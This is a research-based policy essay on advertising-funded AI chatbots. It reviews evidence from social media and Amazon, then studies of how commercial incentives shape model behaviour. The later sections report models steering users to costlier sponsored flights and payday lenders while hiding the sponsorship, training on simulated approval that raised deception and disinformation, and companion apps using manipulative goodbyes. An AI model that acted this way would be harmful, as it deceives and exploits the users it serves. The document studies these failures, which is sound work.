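Advertising pays for things that people would otherwise have to buy. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, makes this objection most fully. Its *Limiting Advertising on AI Platforms Would Be a Mistake* argues that someone has to pay for AI, and that four technology companies alone are on course to spend more than $600 billion on infrastructure in a single year. Adverts move part of the cost from users to businesses that want to reach them. If governments discourage adverts, there will be more paywalls, and people with the least money will lose most.

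OpenAI reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026) that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and that its adverts run in 89 countries. Two months earlier, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), it put advertising revenue at $1 billion a year and said the ad-supported free tier helped keep ChatGPT available to over a billion weekly users.

Those two figures work out at less than a dollar per weekly user per year, so adverts cannot yet be covering much of the cost of free access. ChatGPT also had a free version for about three years before it had adverts, paid for by investors and paying customers. R Street could fairly reply that investors were patient because they expected adverts eventually, and that advertising revenue will grow.

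Goutbeek answers the objection for the uses he wants to protect. If a chatbot has real medical benefits as a therapist, he argues, its makers should have it tested and approved, and health services should provide it. If it has none, nobody suffers an injustice by losing free access to it. I don't think this is quite enough. He himself cites research in which AI companions reduced loneliness, a benefit few doctors would prescribe but people may still value. Many people also use one free chatbot for homework, job applications and company, and a paywall would take all of these away.

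Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in the week it began testing adverts, argues in a New York Times essay reprinted by DT Next that AI companies don't have to choose between showing adverts and excluding people who can't pay. She suggests that businesses using AI for work they once paid people to do could pay a surcharge to fund free access for everyone else, much as American telecoms companies pay into a fund for rural and low-income households. She would also accept adverts if an independent board had binding authority over how people's conversations are used, or if a trust controlled the data on users' behalf.

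*Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026) reviews the economic literature on adverts targeted by people's online behaviour. It concludes that recent privacy rules, which restrict such adverts, have not meaningfully harmed the supply of free products. However, an extra reader costs a news site almost nothing, whereas every chatbot answer uses paid computation. A loss of revenue that a website could absorb might therefore lead a chatbot's developer to ration free use.

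The objection about free access is much stronger against a ban than against the duties a tier would bring. Suppose testing a chatbot for manipulation costs $10 million a year. For a company with a billion users, that is one cent per user, and nobody would add a paywall to recover it. For an app with 100,000 users, it is $100 per user, which would probably close the app. Free access is therefore a good reason to scale the duties to a firm's size, but not to exempt the largest firms.

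### Burdening a lawful business

Advertising is legal, and newspapers have relied on it for centuries. A tier based on how a firm earns money would put extra duties on a careful company because other companies with the same business model had behaved badly. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has long defended a principle that would rule out such a tier. The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes the principle as the view that people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses.

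If this is an objection to any duty that comes before harm, it also applies to training-compute thresholds, which put duties on developers whose models have never hurt anyone. Belli points to European food law, which requires food businesses to keep documented safety procedures whether or not a customer has fallen ill. Complying with such precautions is not a penalty.

This reply leaves a subtler version of the objection unanswered. Rules about hazardous materials make no judgement of the people who handle them, while a rule about incentives presumes that a firm may give in to temptation, which is closer to an accusation. But conflict-of-interest rules rest on the same presumption about people in trusted positions. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its cases, however honest she is. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress barred accounting firms from selling many kinds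 of consulting to companies whose books they audit, because an auditor who wants the consulting work has a reason to overlook problems. Careful firms lost that income too. These rules are probably the best precedent for an incentive tier, and they work without any finding about intent.

They also show that a fair tier would depend on the strength of the conflict and give a firm some way to show that it had removed it. An auditor has a direct conflict because it must judge a customer it wants to please. A chatbot that earns a commission on the products it recommends has a similar conflict, while one that shows a labelled advert for a meal kit under a recipe has a weaker one. O'Reilly says he does not oppose advertising on Amazon, and that a suitable amount helps lesser-known sellers. He objects to adverts that almost entirely displace the best results.

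### Letting business models compete

R Street also argues that users gain from variety, since firms with different business models have to compete for them. Such competition might reduce risk directly. In February 2026 Anthropic ran television adverts mocking the idea of adverts in chatbots, and Altman responded that OpenAI would not put them inside ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had already promised in January to keep adverts separate from answers, but Anthropic's campaign gave Altman a reason to repeat the promise in public.

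Firms that buy AI for their own products may also push developers towards safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) sets out a formal model in which a developer sells AI access to businesses that bear costs when the AI is unsafe. These businesses will pay more for safer AI, so the developer invests in safety to charge them more. In the model, competition among the businesses generally increases that investment. This result suggests that profit and safety do not always conflict.

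However, the mechanism works because the customer who pays is also harmed when something goes wrong. An advertiser loses little when a user becomes dependent on a chatbot, so the same reasoning gives little reason to expect that products funded by advertisers will be safe. Subscribers bear the harm but may not notice it. Their influence is also limited because, as the Canadian internet-law clinic CIPPIC notes, a service funded by its users has to satisfy them only enough to keep them paying.

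Variety can also divide users by what they can pay instead of protecting them. Those who can afford a subscription get a chatbot whose developer has less reason to exploit them, and everyone else gets one with adverts. Switching is also harder once someone has grown attached to a chatbot. Heavy duties on advertising-funded developers could reduce variety, because Google and Meta can afford lawyers and auditors that a new company cannot. Variety is therefore a reason to keep the duties light enough for small firms to meet, but it doesn't justify exempting advertising-funded products from them.

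### Which premises need evidence

The first and fourth premises are empirical. The first needs evidence that advertising has made products worse for their users, and that commercial pressure changes how AI models behave and not only how companies present them. The fourth needs evidence that an incentive trigger identifies harmful firms better than the triggers now in law, and that those firms then change their behavior. The second is partly empirical, because an early warning loses its value if firms soon change how they earn money. The third depends mostly on what the law requires companies to disclose. Whether the tier is fair is a moral question that depends partly on the same facts. If advertising-funded developers harmed their users only slightly more often than others did, most firms in the tier could reasonably complain.

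## What advertising did to social media, search and shopping platforms

Social networks, search engines and online shops sold adverts for years before chatbots did, so they offer the longest record for testing the first premise, that companies harm people because it is profitable. That record is hard to interpret because the services people complain about most sell adverts but also have enormous numbers of users, endless feeds and strangers arguing in public. Any of these might cause harm even without advertising.

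Advertising could make a service worse in two ways. A social network sells its users' attention, so it earns more when they stay longer. An online shop or a search engine sells places on a page, so it can earn more by ranking a paying seller's product above a better one.

### How selling attention changes a product

Advertisers usually pay a platform when someone sees or clicks an advert. Facebook auctions each advertising space and multiplies each bid by the estimated chance that the user will engage with the advert (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*). Suppose a shoe shop bids $2 a click and a travel agency bids $1, but the platform estimates that a particular user has a 1% chance of clicking on the shoe advert and a 3% chance of clicking on the holiday advert. The shoe advert would earn an average of 2 cents per showing and the holiday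 advert 3 cents, so the travel agency wins. Better predictions earn the platform more money, which gives it a reason to collect data about its users.

The platform also earns more when people keep reading. If it places a 3-cent advert after every ten posts, a user who reads 100 posts a day brings in 30 cents and one who reads 120 brings in 36. The extra posts cost the company almost nothing because other users write them, so it looks for posts that will hold people's attention.

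Social media platforms estimate how likely each user is to react to each post and put the highest-scoring posts at the top. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). A simple system might multiply the chance of a like by one and the chance of a reply by ten, then add the results. A friend's holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.2. An insult aimed at a politician, with a 4% chance of a like and an 8% chance of a reply, would score 0.84 and appear first. A system like this can promote posts that make people angry even if nobody at the company wants that.

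Companies also test other new features on a random group of users and tend to keep a feature if those users come back more often, which favours frequent notifications and visible counts of likes. Users who notice which posts get attention may write more posts like them.

Only the first step in this process depends on advertising. A subscription service also benefits when people come back, and could rank posts by predicted engagement for that reason. Evidence that engagement ranking does harm therefore counts against advertising only if advertising makes companies more likely to rank posts this way.

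### What engagement ranking puts in front of people

In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and had them install a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed, and participants rated all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two feeds separates the effect of the ranking from people's own choices about whom to follow. Earlier researchers had often missed that distinction. For example, later studies found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, though many people had blamed YouTube's recommendations.

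The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much something typically varies), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards, by 0.17. Asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, people rated the ranked feed very slightly higher overall but lower on political tweets. Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so they were spending longer with political tweets they said they would rather not see.

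Ranking by what people say they want is only a partial remedy. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt each reader's feed from the tweets that reader had rated most highly, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents stayed at about the same level.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one point in time. It also left out adverts, so it tested the effects of the ranking but not of the advertising funding.

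A larger set of experiments looked for lasting effects. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran them during the 2020 US election with outside academics, who had the final say over the analysis and whose results Meta could not block. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved consenting users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. Those users spent substantially less time on both platforms, which suggests that a company would lose some of its users' time if it abandoned engagement ranking. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. After three months, their political knowledge and their hostility towards the other party had not measurably changed.

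A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut 23,377 users' exposure to posts from their own political side by about a third. It had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes.

These results count against the claim that ranking by engagement polarised the United States, though they may understate its effect because the participants had been using ranked feeds before the experiments began. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* describes a newer study of nearly 5,000 users of X, formerly Twitter. Turning on the ranked feed moved people's opinions to the right, and the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. The researchers, who ran the study without X's involvement, suspected that early exposure has effects that switching off the ranking doesn't reverse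 (PsyPost, *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026).

However, the X result is poor evidence about advertising. The ranking appeared to promote conservative posts and demote traditional media, and X's owner has political aims of his own. Advertisers had been leaving the site, so their money seems unlikely to explain the slant.

### Whether people feel better when they leave

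The same election project tested whether the platforms make people unhappy. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the vote, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Afterwards, all participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

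Leaving Facebook improved this measure by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook improvement would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. The average psychological treatment in a review the researchers cite produced an improvement of 0.27 standard deviations. The Instagram result was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested.

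*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes a similar experiment during France's 2022 presidential election. Pooling its results with those of earlier experiments gives an average well-being gain of 0.05 from leaving Facebook. The effect seems real but small.

A small average effect can hide larger effects in some groups. Allcott and colleagues found signs of a bigger Facebook effect among people over 35 and a bigger Instagram effect among women under 25, though they had not planned those comparisons. All the participants were adults. Each one left while their friends stayed, so the experiment can't show what would happen if everybody left.

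How people used the freed time complicates the case against advertising. Most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other smartphone apps. The experiment therefore compares Facebook and Instagram with other apps, many of which presumably sell adverts too.

### Facebook without the adverts

Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users on a newsfeed without adverts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this group to find out how much worse adverts make the product for users.

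A 2022 survey offered adult Facebook users in 13 countries a random sum between $5 and $100 to deactivate Facebook for a month, and a few of those who accepted were later paid to do it. Based on 53,083 answers, the estimated price at which half of users would agree to leave was $31.95 a month for people without adverts and $31.04 for people with them. The difference of about 90 cents could easily be chance.

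People who had never seen adverts in their Facebook feed did not value Facebook noticeably more than people who had, which is evidence that adverts did not make it much worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that adverts bother people little, or that useful ones make up for annoying ones.

The effect of adverts on time spent is unclear. According to the main text, users with adverts spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, but according to a footnote they spent more. If the main text is right, adverts sent people elsewhere or crowded out posts that would have held them longer.

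The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $3.18 a month, so it might well have missed a true loss of $2 per user, which across a billion users would come to $24 billion a year. Facebook's average worldwide revenue per user was also $3.18 a month at the time, so the study cannot rule out that adverts cost users a good part of what they earned the company.

The price people put on a product is also an imperfect measure of how much it benefits them. Someone who can't stop using Facebook will ask for more money to leave than someone who can. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' study felt slightly better after quitting, although they too wanted to be paid to do it.

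The experiment's most important limit is that it removed adverts from some people's feeds without changing the business that built the product. Ad-free users still had a Facebook designed by a company that advertisers funded and that earned money from attention. This is like studying how dependence on advertisers affects a newspaper's reporting by cutting the adverts out of some readers' copies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge a version of this point, noting that if all users stopped receiving adverts, the content and other parts of the platform would change too.

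The study is decent evidence that the adverts themselves do users little harm, but it offers almost no evidence about how the wish to sell them affects the product. Four of its seven authors worked for Meta, a fifth had done so during the research, and the other two had received unrestricted gifts from the company. These ties are a reason to want an independent replication, but nobody can carry one out without Meta's cooperation.

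### What the documents and trials of 2026 established

The experiments left out children, but American courts have heard cases about them. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles returned verdicts against the platforms on 24 and 25 March 2026.

The Los Angeles case is closer to the mechanism described above. A young woman said she had become addicted to Meta's and Google's platforms as a child, and the jury held both companies liable for harming her mental health. According to AP (2026), the jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. Even if Meta had to pay the entire $6 million award, that would be roughly a quarter of an hour of its 2025 revenue. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.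 Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal a few days later.

In New Mexico, the jury held Meta liable for a different harm, steering children towards sexually explicit material and contact with sexual predators, with $375 million in fines, according to Fair Observer's *Kids' AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms* (2026). In August the judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, most of it for treatment services for young people, according to AP's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

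In the largest case, twenty-nine states took Meta to trial in a federal court in Oakland, California. Their lawyer told the jury that the company had hidden what it knew and put profit before safety. Meta called its safety practices best in class, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*. Eight days after the trial opened, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The sum is about a month of Meta's revenue, which was $201 billion in 2025. Because Meta settled before Mark Zuckerberg testified and before the jury could decide, the states' account of the company's motives remains an allegation.

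Meta also agreed to change its products for children. It will impose a hard cap on daily use, stop push notifications during school hours on weekdays, check users' ages more reliably and limit features such as like counts. Several of these changes reverse design choices one would expect from a business that sells attention, but Ortutay mentions no change to how Meta earns its money.

Internal documents supply the most direct evidence of what Meta knew. In 2020 its scientists worked with the survey company Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to documents that US school districts obtained in a separate lawsuit. The districts allege that Meta then shut the research down (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025).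 Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company dropped the study because its method was flawed, according to TechSpot.

The finding is believable, since the much larger experiment by Allcott and colleagues found an effect in the same direction. The dispute is about why Meta stopped. A company that earned its money from subscriptions would not have been eager to publish such a result either.

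The verdicts and documents support the view that Meta, at least, built products that harmed some young people and had evidence of that harm. The published evidence on Google is thinner and rests mainly on the Los Angeles verdict. Neither jury had to decide whether advertising was the cause. The school districts' suit names Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok, which all sell adverts, so it offers no comparison with a social network funded in another way.

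### Selling the top of the page

On a shopping site, an advertiser can buy the place where the best product would otherwise appear. *Behind the clicks* (Rock, Strauss and colleagues, 2024) compared the most-clicked adverts with the most-clicked unpaid results in more than 2,000 product searches on Amazon. O'Reilly relies on this research for his main example.

O'Reilly reports that Amazon's adverts were on average 17% more expensive than unpaid products and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measure of quality, price and popularity. Adverts typically filled four of the five most prominent places, where shoppers paid less attention to price and relevance than elsewhere on the page. People had learned that the first results were usually good, and many kept clicking them after that stopped being true.

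Sellers also lose, because they now have to pay for placement that their products once earned by being good or popular. O'Reilly argues that they pass some of the cost on to customers. Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato's *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents* treats this as a problem for competition law, since Amazon can ignore some of what it knows about product quality and still profit. At the end of 2023, Amazon's advertising sales were growing by 27% a year and its online shop sales by 9%.

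Amazon said the study overstated limited data and that sponsored results are clearly labeled. It also said that it chooses what to show according to relevance, popularity, price and delivery speed, and that sellers don't have to advertise. Amazon does restrict sponsored places to sellers that meet its standards. But the study found that people click without weighing what they see, so a label doesn't help much.

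A better reason for caution is that the study measured clicks, and a shopper who clicks on an expensive product may still buy the cheap one. Another is that it used Amazon's unpaid ranking to judge quality, and that ranking may itself be biased. In 2021 The Markup's *Amazon puts its own brands first above better rated products* reported that Amazon listed its own brands first. Only 17% of Americans in a survey for The Markup expected this, while half expected the first unpaid result to be the cheapest, best rated or bestselling.

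That second finding matters for risk tiers because no advertiser was involved. Amazon gains when shoppers buy its own brands, and the money comes from the shoppers. A trigger based only on third-party payment would not cover this case.

Paid results can also be useful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Sahni and Zhang in which people used a search engine more when it showed them more adverts, perhaps because the adverts led them to businesses that the ordinary results had missed. Greater use is weak evidence of benefit, as with engagement generally. But the finding fits O'Reilly's view that the problem with adverts on Amazon is how much they displace, not their presence.

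### The comparison nobody has run

To isolate the effect of advertising income, a researcher would need two services that differ only in how they earn money. No published study of social media seems to have found such a pair. The six companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested are funded in different ways, but they are too few, and too different in other respects, to isolate that effect.

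The obstacle is partly practical, because researchers can't randomly assign companies to different ways of making money as they can assign users to different feeds. They have to compare existing companies, but only a handful run large social networks, and most of those sell adverts. The companies also control the data.

The missing comparison with subscription networks could greatly change the verdict on advertising. Suppose that nine in ten advertising-funded social networks would rank posts by engagement, and that this ranking does the same harm wherever a company uses it. Advertising would account for two of every nine cases of engagement ranking among the networks it funds if seven in ten subscription networks would also rank this way, but eight of every nine if only one in ten would. Everything that Milli and colleagues measured and the Los Angeles jury heard could be the same in either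 case.

The economics slightly favor the second world. An advertising network has a stronger reason than a subscription company to use engagement ranking, because it earns money directly from the extra hours. But nobody has measured how much stronger, and a subscription company would also worry about the drop in time spent under a chronological feed.

The gap matters less where an outsider pays for the recommendation itself. On Amazon, the payment moves the product up the page, so a researcher can see its effect by comparing paid and unpaid results within one company. A rule triggered by payments for position, or for a mention in a chatbot's answer, would therefore have stronger evidence behind it than one triggered by advertising revenue in general.

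## Whether commercial incentives change how AI models behave

Unlike a page of Amazon results, a chatbot's reply is usually a single answer with nothing to compare it to. Researchers have therefore tested the models themselves, in some experiments by telling a model to favour a sponsor and in others by training it on what sells. A few recent studies examine what real chatbots show their users.

### How money reaches an answer

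A company's gain from a sale can affect the answers of the AI model it runs only through something the company does to the model, because the model earns nothing.

The quickest way for a company to make a model serve its commercial interests is to change the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that users normally can't see. A travel site could add a sentence asking the model to favour three partner airlines and delete it the next day. Training takes longer. A developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to produce more like the high-scoring ones, so a score based on sales or time spent using the product pushes the model towards outputs that increase them. A company can also compare existing versions of a model and keep the one that brings in the most money.

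Someone has to write a system prompt, so a biased prompt is fairly good evidence of intent. But training a model and choosing between versions of it can produce the same bias even when nobody at the company wants it.

### Telling a model to favour sponsors

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how a system prompt affected 23 models from seven families. Each model played a booking assistant for a travel site that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The prompt suggested favouring those airlines but did not require it. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and picked the sponsoring airlines at random each time so that any brand bias would average out.

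Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The researchers also set three other tasks:

- A user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor.
- A user asked for help with a maths problem, and the sponsors were study services.
- A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost.

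| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored airline without saying it was sponsored | Advertised a study service | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | 47% | over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 25% | 0–1% |

The percentages for undisclosed sponsorship count only the replies that brought up a sponsored airline.

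Models given nearly the same instruction behaved very differently, and none of these three did best on every task. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the payday lenders, although the prompt asked every model to promote them when that was necessary for the user's benefit. But it was the worst of the three at disclosing sponsorship, and Wu and colleagues think this failure could break American rules on deceptive advertising if a company deployed the model that way. GPT-5.1 never advertised a study service but suggested a payday lender in most trials. A model's good result under one kind of commercial pressure is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under another.

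The bias seldom involved lying. In the airline task, Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted about 95% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in this task, so a check for factual errors would have passed both models.

On average, models also recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64.1% of the time) than to those who seemed poorer (48.6%). The richer customers had not agreed to pay extra for a similar flight, though charging them more may seem less bad than charging poorer customers more.

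Wu and colleagues then asked whether a bigger commission made a model more likely to recommend the sponsor. They told each model the site's commission rate and the user's wealth, and fitted an equation with three weights to its choices:

α − β × (extra price ÷ user's wealth) + γ × (commission on the sponsored flight)

A logistic function turns the total into a probability, so a total of 0 gives 50% and a total of 2 gives about 88%. The weight α measures how readily the model recommends the sponsor whatever the stakes, β how much the cost to the user counts against recommending the sponsor, and γ how much the company's gain counts in favour. Most models responded to the cost to the user, but their response to the commission was less consistent.

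Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated this test on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often it recommended the sponsored flight by only a few percentage points, though a human salesperson would probably push harder for the larger commission. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. GPT-3.5 did respond to the instruction to favour a sponsor, so the company's incentive mattered mainly through its decision to write that instruction.

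A company can't always protect its customers by writing a better instruction. When the prompt said to act only in the customer's interest, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in nearly every case, frequently more than 90% of the time.

### How far to trust the percentages

Maier and colleagues repeated all four tasks on twelve models, ten of which anyone can download, and the main results held. The ten downloadable models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, did so 53.0% of the time. The payday-loan result was worse than in the original study. The OpenAI models named or suggested a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the other ten did so in 958 of 1,000.

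The replication also showed that the exact figures depend heavily on how the replies are judged. Another language model reads each reply and decides whether it recommends the sponsor. In the first attempt, this judge reached its length limit before giving a verdict, and the measured recommendation rate was 4.7%. After fixing this, Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three judging models and got rates of 47%, 65% and 71%. The rates of concealed sponsorship varied even more, at 5% with one judge and 33% with another. Differences between models scored by the same judge are therefore more reliable than any single percentage, and the concealment figures are the least reliable.

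A test result may also describe a model that the company no longer offers. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight less often than the original study implied, and Maier and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had updated the model without changing its name.

### What a user can do about it

Maier and colleagues also tried four additions to the user's message, each no longer than thirty tokens (words or pieces of words).

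| What the user added | Sponsored recommendations, ten downloadable models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

The request for a table cut the rate to zero for the two OpenAI models. Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to serve only the customer was less effective, reducing its rate from 45% to 26%.

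The result is less surprising than it looks, because the two best additions told the model to choose the cheapest flight. Shoppers can do that when they know what matters to them and the model has shown them all the options. Someone choosing a pension or a therapist may not know what matters to them or whether they have seen all the options. Users also have to suspect a bias before they think to guard against it.

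Maier and colleagues argue that the payday loans are an exception, because people in financial distress cannot shop around. They think that only the developer's safety training can prevent this harm. This is plausible, but they tested the additions only on the flight task, so nobody knows whether a similar request would have worked for loans.

### What an instructed bias proves

These experiments show how models respond when told to favour sponsors, but they aren't evidence that any company has given that instruction. Wu and colleagues wrote it themselves, and it would have had a similar effect whether the model's developer sold adverts, subscriptions or nothing at all.

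Developers also build models to follow the reasonable instructions of the businesses that use them. A shoe shop's assistant that recommends the shop's shoes is working as it should. The suggestion to favour certain airlines is closer to ordinary salesmanship than a prompt about payday lenders is.

Even so, most models in the experiments didn't refuse to work against their users, so training a model well doesn't guarantee that it will refuse. A company that wanted a biased assistant could get one by writing a single sentence, without a powerful model or any technical skill. Whether it would do so depends on what it has to gain and how scrupulous it is, and testing the model alone can't determine either.

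### Training a model on what sells

Training can create a bias that nobody asked for. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for such a bias in two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, a model wrote two pitches. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different life stories, who said which pitch they preferred and why. El and Zou trained the model only on the pitch the majority chose. In a second version of the method, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The prompts told the models to stay truthful throughout. After training, GPT-4o checked the models' messages on new subjects for false or harmful content.

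In the headline results, sales rose by 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%, and engagement rose by 7.5% while disinformation rose by 188.6%. The sales figure measures the preferences of simulated customers, not purchases. They preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's 56.3% of the time, which is 6.3 points better than a tie. The 6.3% and the 14.0% also come from different versions of Llama, one trained without text feedback and one with it.

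The increases in bad behaviour are relative to low starting points. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 subjects, so their percentages are easy to convert into numbers of messages. The table shows results for the versions trained with text feedback.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
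| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 23 | 27 |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 58 | 74 |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 17 | 49 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 80 | 57 |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to three or four extra pitches in about a thousand. The checker reviewed the pitches three times. In two of those rounds it flagged 26 pitches before training and 26 after, so the whole increase comes from the remaining round. The rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is much larger and appeared in every round. But the same training made Llama's posts both more accurate and more popular.

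Some of the falsehoods were small. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article said at least 78. A company that reviewed a sample of its chatbot's messages could easily miss errors like these.

The main reason for caution is that the audience was simulated. Its members knew only what the messages told them, so an invented detail could persuade them and never disappoint them. Real customers can read reviews and return the product. El and Zou also note that simulated readers may prefer text in their own style. El and Zou checked one result with people, who also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But those people couldn't examine the products either.

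The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou repeated the training with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. These results are decent evidence that training on approval can make a model less honest, though they tell us little about how often this would happen in a real product.

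The experiment's most useful finding for the dispute over risk tiers is that deception sometimes rose even though the instructions forbade it. If a company trained a model this way, an investigator who read every prompt and email might find only requests for accuracy, because the commercial pressure would be in the score used to train the model.

Developers can limit this kind of training by others. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election messages through the company's paid service, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable block on training models to sell products or attract attention.

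### Choosing the version that earns more

No experiment has followed a company as it chose which model to deploy, but results from Wu and colleagues show how much the choice could matter. A booking site might have 1,000 customers who each buy whichever flight the assistant recommends. A sponsored flight costs $1,350 and pays the site a 10% commission, while a similar flight costs $600 and pays nothing. The site would earn $112,050 with a model that recommends the sponsored flight 83% of the time, as Grok 4.1 Fast did, and $37,800 with one that recommends it 28% of the time, as Claude 4.5 Opus did. If the site tried both and kept the more profitable one, it would choose the more biased model, perhaps without knowing why that model earned more.

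The customers would lose far more than the site gained. Each sponsored booking costs a customer an extra $750 and pays the site $135.

Companion apps are the best place to look for the effects of such choices in real products. The manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues counted are evidence of what companies deploy, unlike the flight experiments. The counts don't show what caused the behaviour. A developer might have written clinginess into a character's instructions or trained the model on long conversations. The model might also have picked it up from romantic fiction, in which case commercial incentives would explain only why the company left it in.

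Short tests of new versions could lead a company to keep a manipulative one, because manipulation lengthens conversations at once, while any extra departures come later. Suppose, as before, that the manipulative version raises monthly departures from 10% to 12.5%. In a two-week test with 1,000 users on each version, about 51 people would leave the old version and 65 the new one, a gap that chance could easily produce. The increase in conversation length would be clear. A company that judged the test by conversation length would keep the manipulative version, even if that eventually lost it money. A large company could run a bigger or longer test and detect the extra departures too.

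### Adverts that users don't notice

Companies often rely on complaints and satisfaction ratings to learn when a product has gone wrong. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a user study by Tang and colleagues, suggests that such feedback would not catch advertising inserted into a chatbot's answers. Participants struggled to spot the adverts and rated answers with unlabelled adverts more highly than answers without any. Once they learned about the adverts, they found them manipulative.

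Given the high ratings, a company testing its chatbot on user satisfaction would see no reason to remove hidden adverts and might see a reason to add them. But the later objections show that the ratings did not reflect what people would have wanted if they had known about the adverts. Labels are meant to give users that information, but in the study by Wu and colleagues the models often did not mention the sponsorship when they were not required to.

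### Whether OpenAI keeps adverts out of answers

In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that adverts "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It says it labels the adverts, separates them from the answer and never gives advertisers access to conversations. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views or clicks. OpenAI chooses an advert by matching what advertisers submit with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the adverts the user has responded to.

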